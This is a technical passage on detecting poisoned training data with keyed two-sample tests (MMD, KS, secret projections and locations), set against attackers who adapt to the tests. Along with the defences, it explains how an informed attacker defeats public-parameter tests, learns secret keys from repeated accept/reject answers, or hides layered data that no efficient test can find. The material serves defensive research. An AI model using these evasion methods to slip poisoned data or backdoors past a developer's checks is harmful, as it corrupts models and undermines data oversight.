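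Stouffer's method can't combine these two results, because p = 1 corresponds to an infinite z-score. The developer can instead use the smallest p-value as the combined statistic. Two labellings separate the squares completely and two others separate the raw values completely, so 4 of the 70 labellings have a smallest p-value of 2/70. The combined p-value is 4/70 = 0.057, the same as the Bonferroni correction gives for two tests.

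Adding x⁴ as a third polynomial gives no new information, because it ranks the points exactly as x² does. Bonferroni correction still raises the p-value to 0.086, because there is one more test. The permutation p-value stays at 0.057, because the same four labellings are still the only ones as extreme. With nine random polynomials that overlap considerably, this difference can determine whether a borderline delivery triggers an alarm.

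The permutation repair works for any combined statistic, including Stouffer's sum. Dividing by ℓ or √ℓ then makes no difference, since the divisor rescales the real and shuffled scores equally. But permutation corrects only the false alarm rate. High p-values can still cancel low ones in Stouffer's sum, so the smallest p-value is a better choice against an attacker who can balance most of the tests. The sum would be better if the poison changed all nine test results slightly, because it accumulates weak evidence.

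This resampling scheme needs little computation because the ranks never change, although Yang and Xue describe such schemes for dependent tests as computationally intensive. With 50,000 points per sample, sorting the pooled values once for each of the nine polynomials takes about 15 million comparisons in total. Each shuffle then only requires adding up the ranks of the points labelled "trusted", which is 450,000 additions for all nine tests. The 999 shuffles together take about 450 million additions, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

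## Combining secret keys with multidimensional tests

A secret key can fix the Mann–Whitney test's blind spots. MMD with a Gaussian kernel has none, so with enough data it detects any difference, even if the attacker knows every detail of the test. A key can help MMD only when the samples are too small for this guarantee to be useful, or when the developer saves computing time by using an approximation that has blind spots.

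No key makes two distributions easier to tell apart in principle. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the developer applies a transformation f to both samples, then

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(f(P), f(Q)\big) \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q),$$

because every event that concerns f(x) is also an event that concerns x. With 1% poison, the distance is at most 0.01 before the transformation and at most 0.01 after it. Squaring worked against the two-point attack because Mann–Whitney responds only to P(X < Y), and squaring turned an existing difference into a change in that probability.

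A key can't make up for a small sample either. Suppose 1% of a supplier's data is poisoned and the developer tests 50 points. With probability 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605, none of the 50 is poisoned. The sample is then clean, and a valid test at the 5% level raises an alarm on it at most 5% of the time. The power of any such test, keyed or not, is therefore at most 0.395 + 0.605 × 0.05, or about 43%.

### Keys that change nothing

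Some keys have no effect on the test that follows, so the attacker can work out the result without knowing them.

| Test | Useless keys | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mann–Whitney or KS on one feature | Increasing functions of the feature | The ranks stay the same |
| Gaussian-kernel MMD, energy distance | Rotations | The distances between points stay the same |
| Hotelling's T² | Invertible linear maps | The covariance matrix cancels the map |

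For Hotelling's T², let D be the difference between the sample means and S the estimated covariance matrix. An invertible matrix A changes D to AD and S to ASAᵀ, and the statistic is proportional to

$$(AD)^{\top}(ASA^{\top})^{-1}(AD) = D^{\top}S^{-1}D,$$

so A drops out.

Whether a secret key helps depends on the test. A secret rotation does not help Gaussian-kernel MMD, but applying one before coordinate-wise KS lets it detect changes in correlation, because KS then tests secret combinations of the features instead of the original features.

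Stretching some features by secret amounts does affect MMD, because it changes the distances. The test may then need more or less data, depending on which features the attacker shifts and which ones the key stretches. Suppose the developer secretly doubles 50 of 100 independent features and uses a wide bandwidth. If the attacker shifts one feature, the test needs roughly 27% less data than it would without stretching when the key doubles that feature, and nearly three times as much when it doesn't. If the attacker shifts all features equally, the test needs about 17% more data, whichever 50 features the key doubles.

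### One secret direction

Sliced tests rely on the Cramér–Wold theorem, which requires the projections to agree along every direction. A developer can test only finitely many directions, and publishing the list is unsafe. If two features have a joint density that is positive throughout some disk, then for any finite list of directions there is a different distribution with the same projections along all of them.

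A single random direction avoids this problem. In 2007, Cuesta-Albertos, Fraiman and Ransford, in *A sharp form of the Cramér–Wold theorem*, examined how many projections are really needed to determine a distribution. Their result uses the moments of the distance from the origin, m_k = E‖X‖^k, where X comes from P. Suppose all these moments are finite and

$$\sum_{k\ge 1} m_k^{-1/k} = \infty.$$

Then, if P and Q differ, the directions along which their projections agree have total measure zero. A direction drawn uniformly at random therefore reveals the difference with probability 1, given enough data. A companion paper by Cuesta-Albertos, Fraiman and Ransford, *Random projections and goodness-of-fit tests in infinite-dimensional spaces*, used this idea to build two-sample tests that also work for infinite-dimensional data, such as curves.

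The moment condition limits how quickly the moments can grow. Bounded data always satisfy it. An MNIST image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has length at most √784 = 28, so every term of the sum is at least 1/28 and the sum is infinite. The log-normal distribution, a common model for file sizes and payments, violates the condition. For a single standard log-normal feature, m_k = exp(k²/2), so the terms are exp(−k/2) and add up to only 1.54.

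Without the condition, the theorem fails. Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford (2021) explain in *Application of the Cramér–Wold theorem to testing for invariance under group actions* that two different distributions can then agree along a whole range of directions, so a random direction can miss the difference with positive probability at any sample size.

The condition applies only to P, the distribution of the trusted data, so an attacker can't violate it by choosing unusual poisoned data. A developer whose data has heavy-tailed features can also enforce the condition by replacing each value x with arctan x before projecting. This bounds the data and keeps different values different, so it hides no differences between distributions. *Weak convergence from projections along a positive-measure set of directions* (Cholaquidis and Hernández-Banadik, 2026) proves a related result with conditions on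 the one-dimensional projections instead of the full distribution. The proof needs them only along as many independent directions as there are features.

The proof also shows why random directions work. For each k, the difference between the k-th moments of the two projections is a polynomial in the coordinates of the direction. Unless this polynomial is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of directions with measure zero.

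In the earlier example, the correlation between two standard normal features rises from 0 to 0.5. The variance of the incoming data along a direction at angle θ to the first feature is then 1 + 0.5 sin 2θ, while the variance of the trusted data is 1 in every direction. The two variances are equal only at 0° and 90°, the directions of the original features, which are the only directions coordinate-wise testing uses.

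The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed to detect a difference along a given direction. The table shows the largest gap between the projected distribution functions and the sample size at which the 5% KS threshold falls to that gap.

| Angle to the first feature | Incoming variance | KS gap | Points per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 5° | 1.09 | 0.010 | 36,000 |
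| 22.5° | 1.35 | 0.037 | 2,800 |
| 45° | 1.5 | 0.049 | 1,550 |
| 135° | 0.5 | 0.083 | 540 |

One in nine random directions lies within 5° of one of the two axes, and with such a direction the developer would need more than 30,000 points per sample.

Secret directions don't help the Mann–Whitney test distinguish two distributions that are symmetric about the same centre. Their projections along any direction are also symmetric about a shared centre, so P(X < Y) stays at 1/2. This includes any change in covariance between Gaussian distributions with equal means.

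For some families of distributions, a fixed list of directions is enough. *A Cramér–Wold theorem for elliptical distributions* (Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford, 2022) proves that a suitable set of (d² + d)/2 lines distinguishes any two elliptical distributions with d features, without a moment condition. For MNIST, that would be 307,720 lines. The result gives little protection against poisoning, because an attacker has no reason to keep the incoming distribution elliptical.

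### Secret projections followed by KS

The first workable design applies KS along several secret directions:

1. The developer draws K random directions, for example by drawing d standard normal numbers for each and dividing by the length of the resulting vector.
2. The developer projects both samples onto each direction.
3. A KS test compares the two samples along each direction.
4. The developer raises an alarm if any p-value is at most 0.05/K.

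The computation is the same as for an ordinary sliced test. For continuous data, the KS formula gives a valid threshold along each direction, so no permutations are needed.

Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford used similar steps in 2021 to test whether a distribution stays the same under transformations such as reordering the features. One of their tests applies the KS formula to a single projection for each transformation. Another takes the largest KS statistic over several projections, which increases power. The null distribution of that maximum depends on the data, so they set its threshold by resampling. Cuesta-Albertos, García-Portugués and colleagues (2019), in *Goodness-of-fit tests for the functional linear model*, combined p-values from several projections with the false discovery rate method, which uses all the ordered p-values, not only the smallest.

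Testing more directions reduces the risk of an unlucky draw but makes the correction stricter. With 50,000 points per sample, the alarm threshold is a gap of 0.0086 when testing one direction and 0.0129 for each direction when testing 100. Poison at 1% can't move any distribution function by more than 0.01, so a test with 100 directions will often miss it, even if the poison lies entirely outside the clean data. The threshold for 100 directions falls to 0.01 only at about 83,000 points per sample.

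A shift in the mean is also harder to detect along a random direction. If 100 independent features each have variance 1 and the mean moves by a distance of 0.5, a developer who knows the direction of the shift can compare means along it and needs about 63 points per sample for 80% power. Along a random direction, the shift has a root-mean-square size of 0.5/√100 = 0.05, a tenth of the original, and detecting a shift of that size takes 100 times as many points, about 6,300 per sample.

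Even this is optimistic for a single key, because the shift is smaller than 0.034 along half of all directions. The developer needs about 47,000 points to reach 80% power, averaged over the choice of direction. Using 100 secret directions reduces this to about 870 points.

| Comparison | Shift in one feature | Shift spread over all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Means along the known direction | 63 | 63 |
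| Coordinate-wise means | 150 | 1,430 |
| MMD or energy distance | 310 | 310 |
| Means along 100 secret directions | 870 | 870 |
| Means along one secret direction | 47,000 | 47,000 |

An attacker who knows that the developer tests each feature separately will spread the shift over all the features, which raises the number of points needed to detect it from 150 to 1,430. If the developer tests along secret directions instead, detection takes 870 points however the attacker distributes the shift. That is more than separate tests need for a sparse shift, but fewer than they need in the worst case. MMD needs only 310 points for either kind of shift and doesn't require a key, so secret projections make sense mainly when the samples are too large for the full MMD. KS would need more points than these comparisons of means.

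*Two statistical problems for multivariate mixture distributions* (Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford, 2025) describes variation between draws as a significant drawback of random projections. It also describes how many directions are needed for a reliable result as an open question in many applications.

### Secret locations

A key can also select points in the feature space. Chwialkowski, Ramdas and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Two-Sample Testing with Analytic Representations of Probability Measures*, introduced the mean-embedding test, which compares the two samples' average similarity to a few random locations. In a keyed version, the developer would keep the locations secret:

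1. The developer draws J locations t₁, …, t_J, for example from a normal distribution scaled to the trusted data.
2. The computer calculates the similarity k(x, t_j) between every point and every location.
3. It pairs each trusted point x_i with an incoming point y_i and lists the J differences k(x_i, t_j) − k(y_i, t_j) in a vector z_i.
4. With z̄ for the average of these vectors and Σ̂ for their covariance matrix, it calculates

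$$S = n\,\bar z^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\bar z.$$

If the samples share a distribution, S approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with J degrees of freedom. With ten locations, the 5% threshold is 18.3. For 50,000 points per sample and 784 features, computing the similarities takes about 800 million multiplications, compared with several trillion for the full kernel matrix.

Chwialkowski and colleagues proved that, with a Gaussian kernel, even one random location is enough to detect any difference with probability 1 as the samples grow. Unlike the projection theorem, this result needs no moment condition. The difference between the two average similarities varies so smoothly with the location that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.

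The eight points from the earlier example illustrate this. The trusted points lie along one diagonal of a square and the incoming points along the other. With a bandwidth of 2, the average similarity to the location (4, 4) is 0.48 for the trusted points and 0.22 for the incoming ones. The two averages are equal everywhere on the vertical and horizontal lines through (2.5, 2.5), because reflection in either line turns one sample into the other. A location drawn at random from the plane has no chance of falling exactly on either line, but one close to a line gives only a small difference between the averages.

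Keeping the locations secret matters more for this test than for the full MMD. If the attacker knows ten locations, then by Carathéodory's theorem some distribution on at most 11 points has the same ten average similarities as the clean data. The attacker could poison an otherwise clean delivery with samples from this distribution, and the test could not detect them at any sample size. If the developer draws new locations after receiving the delivery, the same poison will almost certainly change the average similarities.

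The secret key has to determine the locations. Mixing the J similarities with a secret invertible matrix afterwards would not change S, because S has the same form as Hotelling's T², which invertible linear transformations don't change.

Chwialkowski and colleagues tested the method on Gaussian data in which only one feature differed, with 10,000 points per sample and three random locations. They used up to 1,000 features for a change in the mean and up to 2,500 for a change in variance. The mean-embedding test had the highest power of the tests they ran, with an especially large lead for changes in variance. They did not run the full MMD at this sample size because it took too much computation. On a harder problem, where two grids of small Gaussian clusters differed only in cluster shape, the full MMD needed the fewest points, reaching a power of 1 with 1,400. However, the mean-embedding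 test gave more power for the same computing time.

Random locations still lose some power. With a very wide kernel, the similarity to a location is close to a linear function of the data, so ten locations act much like ten random projections combined in Hotelling's T². In 100 dimensions, these projections retain on average a tenth of the squared length of a mean shift. For the shift of 0.5, the test needs roughly 1,300 points per sample with a typical draw of locations, about four times as many as MMD needs.

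Choosing the locations to maximize power recovers part of this loss. But, as *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) points out, the developer must then split the data, using one part to choose the locations and the other to run the test. Because the required sample size grows as 1/ε², testing on half of the data raises the smallest detectable poison fraction ε by about 41%. An attacker who knows the optimization procedure and the trusted distribution may also be able to roughly predict the chosen locations, which they couldn't do if the locations were random.

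The same paper notes that the matrix Σ̂ sometimes has no inverse and that the test requires samples of equal size. A developer with fewer trusted than incoming points would have to discard some incoming points or use the version of Hotelling's T² for samples of unequal size.

### Secret Fourier features

When the developer approximates MMD with random Fourier features, the key can be the list of ℓ random vectors w, called frequencies. Each frequency contributes an average cosine and an average sine. To set the threshold, the developer keeps the frequencies fixed and permutes the tags "trusted" and "incoming". With ℓ = 1,000, 784 features and 50,000 points per sample, computing the products w·x takes about 78 billion multiplications. Summing the stored cosines and sines again for each permutation takes about 200 million additions.

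If the frequencies are public, the attacker can match all 2,000 averages with at most 2,001 distinct points. Secret frequencies prevent this direct construction, but they don't give the guarantee that secret locations do. Chwialkowski and colleagues proved that for any number of random frequencies and any small probability η, there is an infinite family of different distributions, any two of which agree at every drawn frequency with probability at least 1 − η. Secrecy doesn't help here, because an attacker can construct the family knowing only how many frequencies the developer draws and from what distribution.

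The members of that family differ only at frequencies very close to zero. They are so spread out that the cosines and sines average to exactly zero at nearly every frequency the developer might draw. The proof rules out a general guarantee like the one for random locations. It doesn't establish that an attacker facing a particular trusted distribution could also confine the difference to frequencies near zero.

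To remedy this, Chwialkowski and colleagues propose multiplying each point's cosine and sine by a weight f(x) that falls smoothly with distance from the origin. This blends the differences at neighbouring frequencies, so a difference confined to a narrow band also affects frequencies outside it. A single random frequency then distinguishes the distributions with probability 1, provided that both have integrable characteristic functions. The characteristic function gives the average cosine and sine at every frequency, and it can be integrable only if the distribution has a bounded density. With J frequencies, the test again uses Hotelling's T² but with 2J degrees of freedom, so the threshold for ten frequencies is 31.4. Ten frequencies take about as much computation as ten locations.

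Poison made of exact copies of one image has no density, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The developer can fix this by adding a little independent Gaussian noise to every point in both samples. The noise gives both distributions a smooth density and can't make two different distributions equal, though it makes fine differences harder to detect.

In a physics experiment with four features, this smoothed test had higher power than the full MMD at the sample sizes where Chwialkowski and colleagues could run both. They chose each test's scale on separate training data to maximize its power. A test that takes less compute can therefore detect some differences better than MMD, but this experiment did not involve an adversary.

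### Secret nonlinear maps

A nonlinear map can change distances and ranks in ways that rotations and linear projections cannot. The simplest one projects the centred data onto a secret direction and squares the result. This makes Mann–Whitney sensitive to changes in covariance. In the correlation example, if the direction is the 45° diagonal, P(X < Y) rises from 0.5 to

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{1.5} \approx 0.564$$

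after squaring. Mann–Whitney then needs about 320 points per sample for 80% power, whereas without squaring no amount of data would be enough.

For images, the key could be the seed that generates the weights of an untrained neural network. The developer passes both samples through the network and compares the two sets of outputs with KS or MMD. A single layer that turns 784 pixels into 32 numbers takes 2.5 billion multiplications for 100,000 images. KS can use its formula to get a p-value for each of the 32 outputs, with a Bonferroni correction, while MMD needs permutations with the weights held fixed to get its p-value.

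Random weights don't necessarily reduce a test's power to detect ordinary shifts. In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, the KS test did slightly better on the outputs of an untrained encoder than on raw pixels.

A network that reduces 784 numbers to 32 loses some information, and the key determines which. The deep kernel that Koch and colleagues used on retinal images can still detect changes in the lost information if the developer replaces its trained network with one generated by the key. That kernel gives weight c to a Gaussian kernel on the original data and weight 1 − c to a kernel that also uses the network's outputs. Its squared MMD is therefore at least c times that of the Gaussian kernel alone, so as long as c is above 0, the squared MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, whatever the key. The key makes little difference if c is close to 1, but if c is close to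 0, the test may need far more data to detect changes in what the network discards. The test also takes as much computation as the full MMD, plus one pass through the network per point.

Cheng and colleagues suggest B-splines, which are smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces, as an alternative to their polynomials. They require only that different keys give significantly different functions. They also list multidimensional tests, such as deep Gaussianization, among the tests a developer could run after a keyed transformation.

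Large differences between keys are not enough to make a good test, though. Cheng and colleagues propose a secret permutation of the plane for a random number generator test that uses the smallest distance between points in a square. If a developer scrambled the feature space this way before running MMD, this would scatter nearby points, and a tight cluster of poison would no longer stand out unless its points were exact copies. A smoother map is therefore safer.

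### Which designs researchers have tested

Cheng and colleagues tested secret polynomials with Mann–Whitney against synthetic poison in one dimension, but did not test the multidimensional variants they mention. The four designs above combine known parts, and the evidence for those parts comes from problems without an attacker. Grossi and colleagues tried KS on random projections of generated physics data. Chwialkowski and colleagues used random locations and smoothed frequencies on physics measurements, music and simulated data. Chatalic and colleagues tested ordinary random Fourier features on altered Gaussian data and simulated collisions. All three groups used random choices to save computation.

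*Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker can greatly reduce the power of several multidimensional tests on finite samples, including the mean-embedding test, by making small changes to the incoming points. A direct test of whether secret keys help would give the attacker the full design except for the key, then compare alarm rates on the same poison for public locations or directions, secret ones, and the full MMD.

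## What an informed adversary changes

The sample sizes calculated so far mostly assume that the attacker does not adapt the poison to the test, so how far a developer can rely on them depends on what the attacker knows.

An attacker who knows nothing about the test designs the poison only to affect the model. The test can still miss the poison if the poison fraction is small or if it happens to change the data in a way the test is not sensitive to. The experiments on standard backdoor attacks mostly involve this kind of attacker.

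An attacker who knows the test but not the key can look for harmful data that pass it. Cheng and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, following a principle the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. If the test has no key, an attacker with some clean data can run it privately before delivering any data.

An attacker who also sees repeated accept or reject decisions can use them to learn about the key, so a key that is safe for one delivery may become unsafe if it is reused for many.

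An attacker may also be able to edit a particular sample after seeing it, which violates the power formulas' assumption that incoming points are independent draws from a fixed distribution. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) compares this attacker with one who follows a rule fixed in advance, for the simpler problem of choosing between two known distributions. If a test errs at most 5% of the time when an attacker removes a share 2ε of the points by a fixed rule, a similar amount of data is enough to keep errors to 10% against an attacker who removes a share ε after seeing the sample. This result does not cover two-sample tests, where the developer knows neither distribution exactly.

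### Small alterations and ensembles of tests

Xu and colleagues measured the power of six multidimensional tests before and after an attacker altered the incoming sample. The two samples came from different distributions, so an alarm was always correct. The attacker could change every incoming point, but could change each feature only within a small bound. On MNIST the bound was 0.05 per pixel, whereas attacks on digit classifiers use up to 0.3. People could barely see the changes.

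The table gives each test's power on MNIST with 500 test images per sample. In the third column, the attacker knows everything about the tests, including their trained parameters. In the last column, the attacker knows the type of each test but has to train substitutes on other data.

| Test | Unaltered | Altered, parameters known | Altered, parameters hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, deep kernel | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
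| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Classifier, predicted labels | 1.00 | under 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Classifier, confidence scores | 1.00 | under 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Mean embedding | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Smoothed frequencies | 0.39 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Alarm if any of the six rejects | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

Running all six tests did not reliably help. Against the fully informed attacker, this ensemble had a power of 0.85 on simulated two-dimensional clusters, but only 0.43 on CIFAR-10 and 0.42 on particle-physics data. Even these figures overstate how well the ensemble works, because it raises an alarm if any test rejects at the 5% level. Without a correction for running six tests, its false alarm rate could be as high as 30%.

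These results are consistent with the theorem that MMD with a Gaussian kernel detects any difference between two distributions given enough data. The theorem assumes that the distributions stay fixed as the samples grow, but here the attacker adjusts a sample of limited size. On MNIST, the ensemble's power against altered data rose as the test samples grew from 100 to 500 images but stayed far below its power on unaltered data.

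The last column reports the closest thing to an experiment on keys for multidimensional tests. Hiding the parameters helped the deep kernel and the classifiers considerably, probably because two networks trained on different data can end up with different weights. It made no difference to the mean-embedding test, probably because Xu and colleagues chose its locations by optimization, which makes them easier to predict than random ones. The experiment did not include random locations.

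The setting also differs from training-data poisoning. Nobody trained a model on the altered samples, so the experiment does not measure harm. The attacker also controlled every incoming point, whereas a poisoner usually controls a small share and must use it to change what the model learns. Xu and colleagues left to future work whether fewer altered points could fool the tests.

### Kernels trained on altered data

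As a defence, Xu and colleagues trained the deep kernel on altered samples, so it learned features that still separated the distributions after the alteration. The ordinary deep kernel had a power of 1.00 on all five unaltered datasets.

| Data | Ordinary kernel, altered | Robust kernel, unaltered | Robust kernel, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
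| Simulated clusters, two dimensions | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Simulated clusters, many dimensions | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Particle physics | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

The defence worked very well on the two image datasets and badly on the other three. On the high-dimensional clusters, it lost much of its power on unaltered data and all of it on altered data. Xu and colleagues suspect that the altered training samples made learning too hard there, and that the kernel needed more data.

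Even the image results have limits. The training and the attack used the same bound on the alterations, which a real attacker could exceed. The attack also targeted the robust kernel and the six other tests together, so an attack aimed at the robust kernel alone might lower its power further. A developer would also need examples of the difference to train on, and there are none for an unknown kind of poison.

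### Tests that tolerate corrupted points

*Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption* (Schrab and Kim, 2024) addresses the opposite error, false alarms. An ordinary permutation test controls them only if all the points are genuine. If both samples come from the same distribution but someone replaces a few points with arbitrary values, the test may reject almost every time. Schrab and Kim want the false alarm rate to stay at or below 5% when at most r points are corrupted. The developer chooses r in advance.

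Their main method raises the alarm threshold. Let Δ be the most that changing a single point can move the test statistic, and let q be the usual permutation threshold. The robust test raises an alarm only if

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}} > q + 2r\Delta.$$

One rΔ allows for the effect of the corrupted points on the statistic, and the other for their effect on the permuted values that determine q. For a Gaussian kernel, Δ is at most √2/n, where n is the size of the smaller sample.

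In one experiment, two samples each had 2,000 points with 50 features, and the researchers replaced points in one sample with values far from the rest. The ordinary MMD test rejected every time once some points were corrupted. The robust test kept its rejection rate below 5% as long as no more than r points were corrupted, with r set to 200, 500 or 800. Beyond r, its power eventually rose to 1, though sometimes only when far more than r points were corrupted. Word counts from film reviews gave the same pattern.

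The robust test counts a delivery as acceptable if at most r points are corrupted, so it accepts small amounts of poison by design. This is useful if a developer expects some harmless errors, such as damaged scans, and wants an alarm only if the rest of the data has changed. It also prevents a saboteur from getting good deliveries refused by adding a few bizarre records. But a developer worried about poisoning usually wants an alarm for those few records, because they may be the attack.

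Suppose each sample has 50,000 points and the developer tolerates r = 500 corrupted ones. The extra margin is 2 × 500 × √2/50,000, or 0.028. The largest possible MMD with this kernel is √2, so 1% poison can produce an MMD of at most 0.014. Even poison that looks nothing like clean data will normally pass until it exceeds 2% of the delivery. If the developer sets r to half the sample size, the margin reaches √2 and the test can never raise an alarm.

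Schrab and Kim proved that no test can do substantially better under their definition. A difference is detectable only if the MMD between the uncorrupted distributions exceeds a constant times the larger of 1/√n and r/n. As long as r is below roughly √n (about 220 for 50,000 points), the first term is larger, and tolerating corruption does not worsen this rate.

This offers limited reassurance for poison detection. Corrupting √n points moves the MMD by about as much as chance does, so tolerating them barely weakens a test, mainly because an ordinary test already has trouble detecting them. For the largest language model that Souly and colleagues trained, √n is about 12,000 documents, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor.

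### Repeated decisions

Cheng and colleagues specify that the developer should draw new secret polynomials before each test. Their experiment used the same nine throughout, so it did not measure the effect of redrawing them. They also caution that their scenario assumes nobody uses the model until training is complete. If the attacker can use the model between rounds of training, its behaviour may reveal whether it learned from the poison, even if the test's decisions are kept confidential.

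A theorem in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) shows how much such leaks can matter. It concerns linear sketches, which summarize a long list of numbers x by a shorter list Ax, where A is a secret random matrix. The defender uses Ax to decide whether the Euclidean length of x is at most 1 or at least some larger number B. The attacker chooses the inputs and sees only these yes-or-no answers.

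Hardt and Woodruff proved that an attacker can find inputs on which the sketch often gives the wrong answer, using a number of queries polynomial in B and in the number of rows of A. The theorem holds for every linear sketch unless A has nearly as many rows as x has entries. It also holds however much computing power the defender has, so cryptography cannot protect the sketch. The attacker gradually learns from the answers which directions A measures, and the sketch gives no information about the others.

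A test that compares sample means along secret directions has the same structure, with x as the difference between the two means. With 100 features, ten secret directions leave a 90-dimensional space unmeasured. The theorem doesn't give the number of deliveries an attacker would need. It assumes the attacker can submit any list of numbers, while real deliveries must resemble data and contain sampling noise. It also doesn't directly cover a KS test on each projection, which depends on more than the means.

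Researchers have a better idea of how long secrecy protects one particular sketch, CountSketch, which uses random linear measurements to find the largest entries in a list. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker can defeat the standard version with about as many queries as the sketch has numbers. The paper's more robust version withstands about the square of that. Ignoring constants, a sketch of 1,000 numbers would last for roughly a thousand queries in the standard version and a million in the robust one. A supplier who delivers once a month would need 83 years to make a thousand deliveries, but an automated upload service might accept that many in a day.

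In *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026), Woodruff and Zhou point out that ordinary feedback, as well as a malicious attacker, can make inputs depend on an algorithm's randomness. An honest supplier who keeps revising a rejected dataset until it passes is also fitting the data to the test.

### Fresh keys and limited feedback

If the developer draws a new key for every delivery, earlier answers don't help an adversary predict the next key. Hardt and Woodruff note that this is not always possible, because some systems keep only the sketch and discard the data. A developer who keeps the trusted sample and the delivery can transform both again with the new key, which takes little computation if the key selects random directions. Replacing a trained kernel takes more computation, and the experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that retraining may not change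 the kernel enough.

An attacker can still resubmit a poisoned dataset when the test uses a fresh key each time. If the test has a 1% chance of missing the dataset on each submission, an attacker who submits it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it accepted at least once. The trusted sample also stays the same, so the attacker can still learn from repeated decisions how that sample happens to differ from the distribution it was drawn from.

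Limiting feedback helps with both problems. Suppose a supplier can make at most 100 deliveries. If the supplier learns every decision, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of answers. If the developer drops the supplier after a second refusal, there are only 5,051 possible sequences. Any attack strategy can then produce at most 5,050 different deliveries, because each delivery depends only on the answers before it. If the test misses each of these with probability at most one in a million, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is at most about 0.5%, even if the key never changes.

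Woodruff and Zhou describe several methods based on this principle, which work when an algorithm's output changes only a few times. When the poisoned fraction is small, however, two-sample tests miss the poison far more often than once in a million. A strict limit also hurts honest suppliers. At a 5% false alarm rate, a supplier of clean data has a 96% chance of at least two refusals in 100 deliveries.

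Another option is to add noise to the decisions. Differential privacy adds random noise so that an output reveals little about any single item of secret data. Woodruff and Zhou report that researchers have used it to hide an algorithm's internal randomness, using much less memory than earlier methods. But Hardt and Woodruff's theorem implies that differential privacy can't protect a linear sketch through polynomially many questions about length. Schrab and Kim offer a differentially private version of their test, but its noise protects individual data points, not a key.

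### Differences that no efficient test can find

If a widely held assumption in cryptography is correct, even a single delivery can differ greatly from clean data without any practical test detecting it. *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) describes such distributions. LWE stands for "learning with errors", the problem of recovering a secret from noisy linear equations. Many encryption schemes rely on its difficulty, including some designed to withstand quantum computers.

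In the version most relevant here, the data look exactly like a standard Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to a secret one. Along the secret direction, they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers. The parameter γ sets the density of the layers, and β sets their thickness relative to the spacing. When β is small, the layered distribution and the Gaussian hardly overlap. Someone who knew the direction and the spacing could distinguish the two using a few dozen points, by counting how many fall between the layers.

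Bruna and colleagues proved that finding the difference without that knowledge is hard. Let d be the number of features, and call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of d. Suppose that γ is at least 2√d and that γ/β also grows no faster than some power of d. Then any efficient algorithm that distinguishes the layered data from a Gaussian would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximately solving certain lattice problems, which concern short vectors in regular grids of points. Most researchers believe that no such quantum algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

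Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, linked the problem directly to ordinary LWE. Their proof needs to assume hardness only for conventional computers, and it extends the result to much smaller values of γ if LWE is as hard as cryptographers believe. More data would not remove the difficulty. When the secret direction involves few features, they showed that a number of points growing only as a power of log d is enough in principle, but their algorithm for using them is inefficient.

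This is compatible with the guarantee that Gaussian-kernel MMD will detect the layers given enough data. MMD's computation grows as N²d, where N is the number of points. If the N required for detection grew only as a fixed power of d, MMD would be an efficient test and would break the assumption. So if the assumption holds, the required N must grow faster than every power of d.

A secret key doesn't help, because a keyed test that runs in reasonable time is still an efficient algorithm. With 784 features and γ = 56, the layers are about 0.045 standard deviations apart. Projecting onto a direction one degree away from the secret one removes about 95% of the layer pattern, and a random direction has practically no chance of coming that close. Diluting the layered data with clean Gaussian data doesn't make it easier to detect, because anyone who could recognize the mixture could recognize the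 layered data by first mixing it with Gaussian data.

The theorem describes how the difficulty of detecting poison grows with the number of features, but it doesn't show that poison in real datasets is undetectable. It gives no minimum computing time for 784 features, let alone for the eight numbers an encoder might produce. It also holds only under narrow conditions. Bruna and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for layers with no thickness, and a simple one based on the covariance matrix whose running time grows as exp(γ²), which is manageable when γ is small. For the related problem in which each point comes with a noisy label, *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) gives a method whose running time is d raised to a power proportional to γ². Real images and text are not Gaussian, and the theorem doesn't show that an attacker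 could hide a useful attack in them this way, while many known backdoors leave traces that detectors find easily.

Training a model and measuring its accuracy is also an efficient test. If layered data visibly lowered accuracy compared with Gaussian data, the developer could use that drop to detect the data, which the theorem rules out under the lattice assumption. Layered data therefore can't cause harm that the developer could measure without knowing the secret. The argument doesn't cover a backdoor that only the attacker knows how to trigger, because the developer has no examples of the trigger to test. Gupte and colleagues mention that other researchers have used the hardness of continuous LWE to show that backdoors in certain models are hard to detect.
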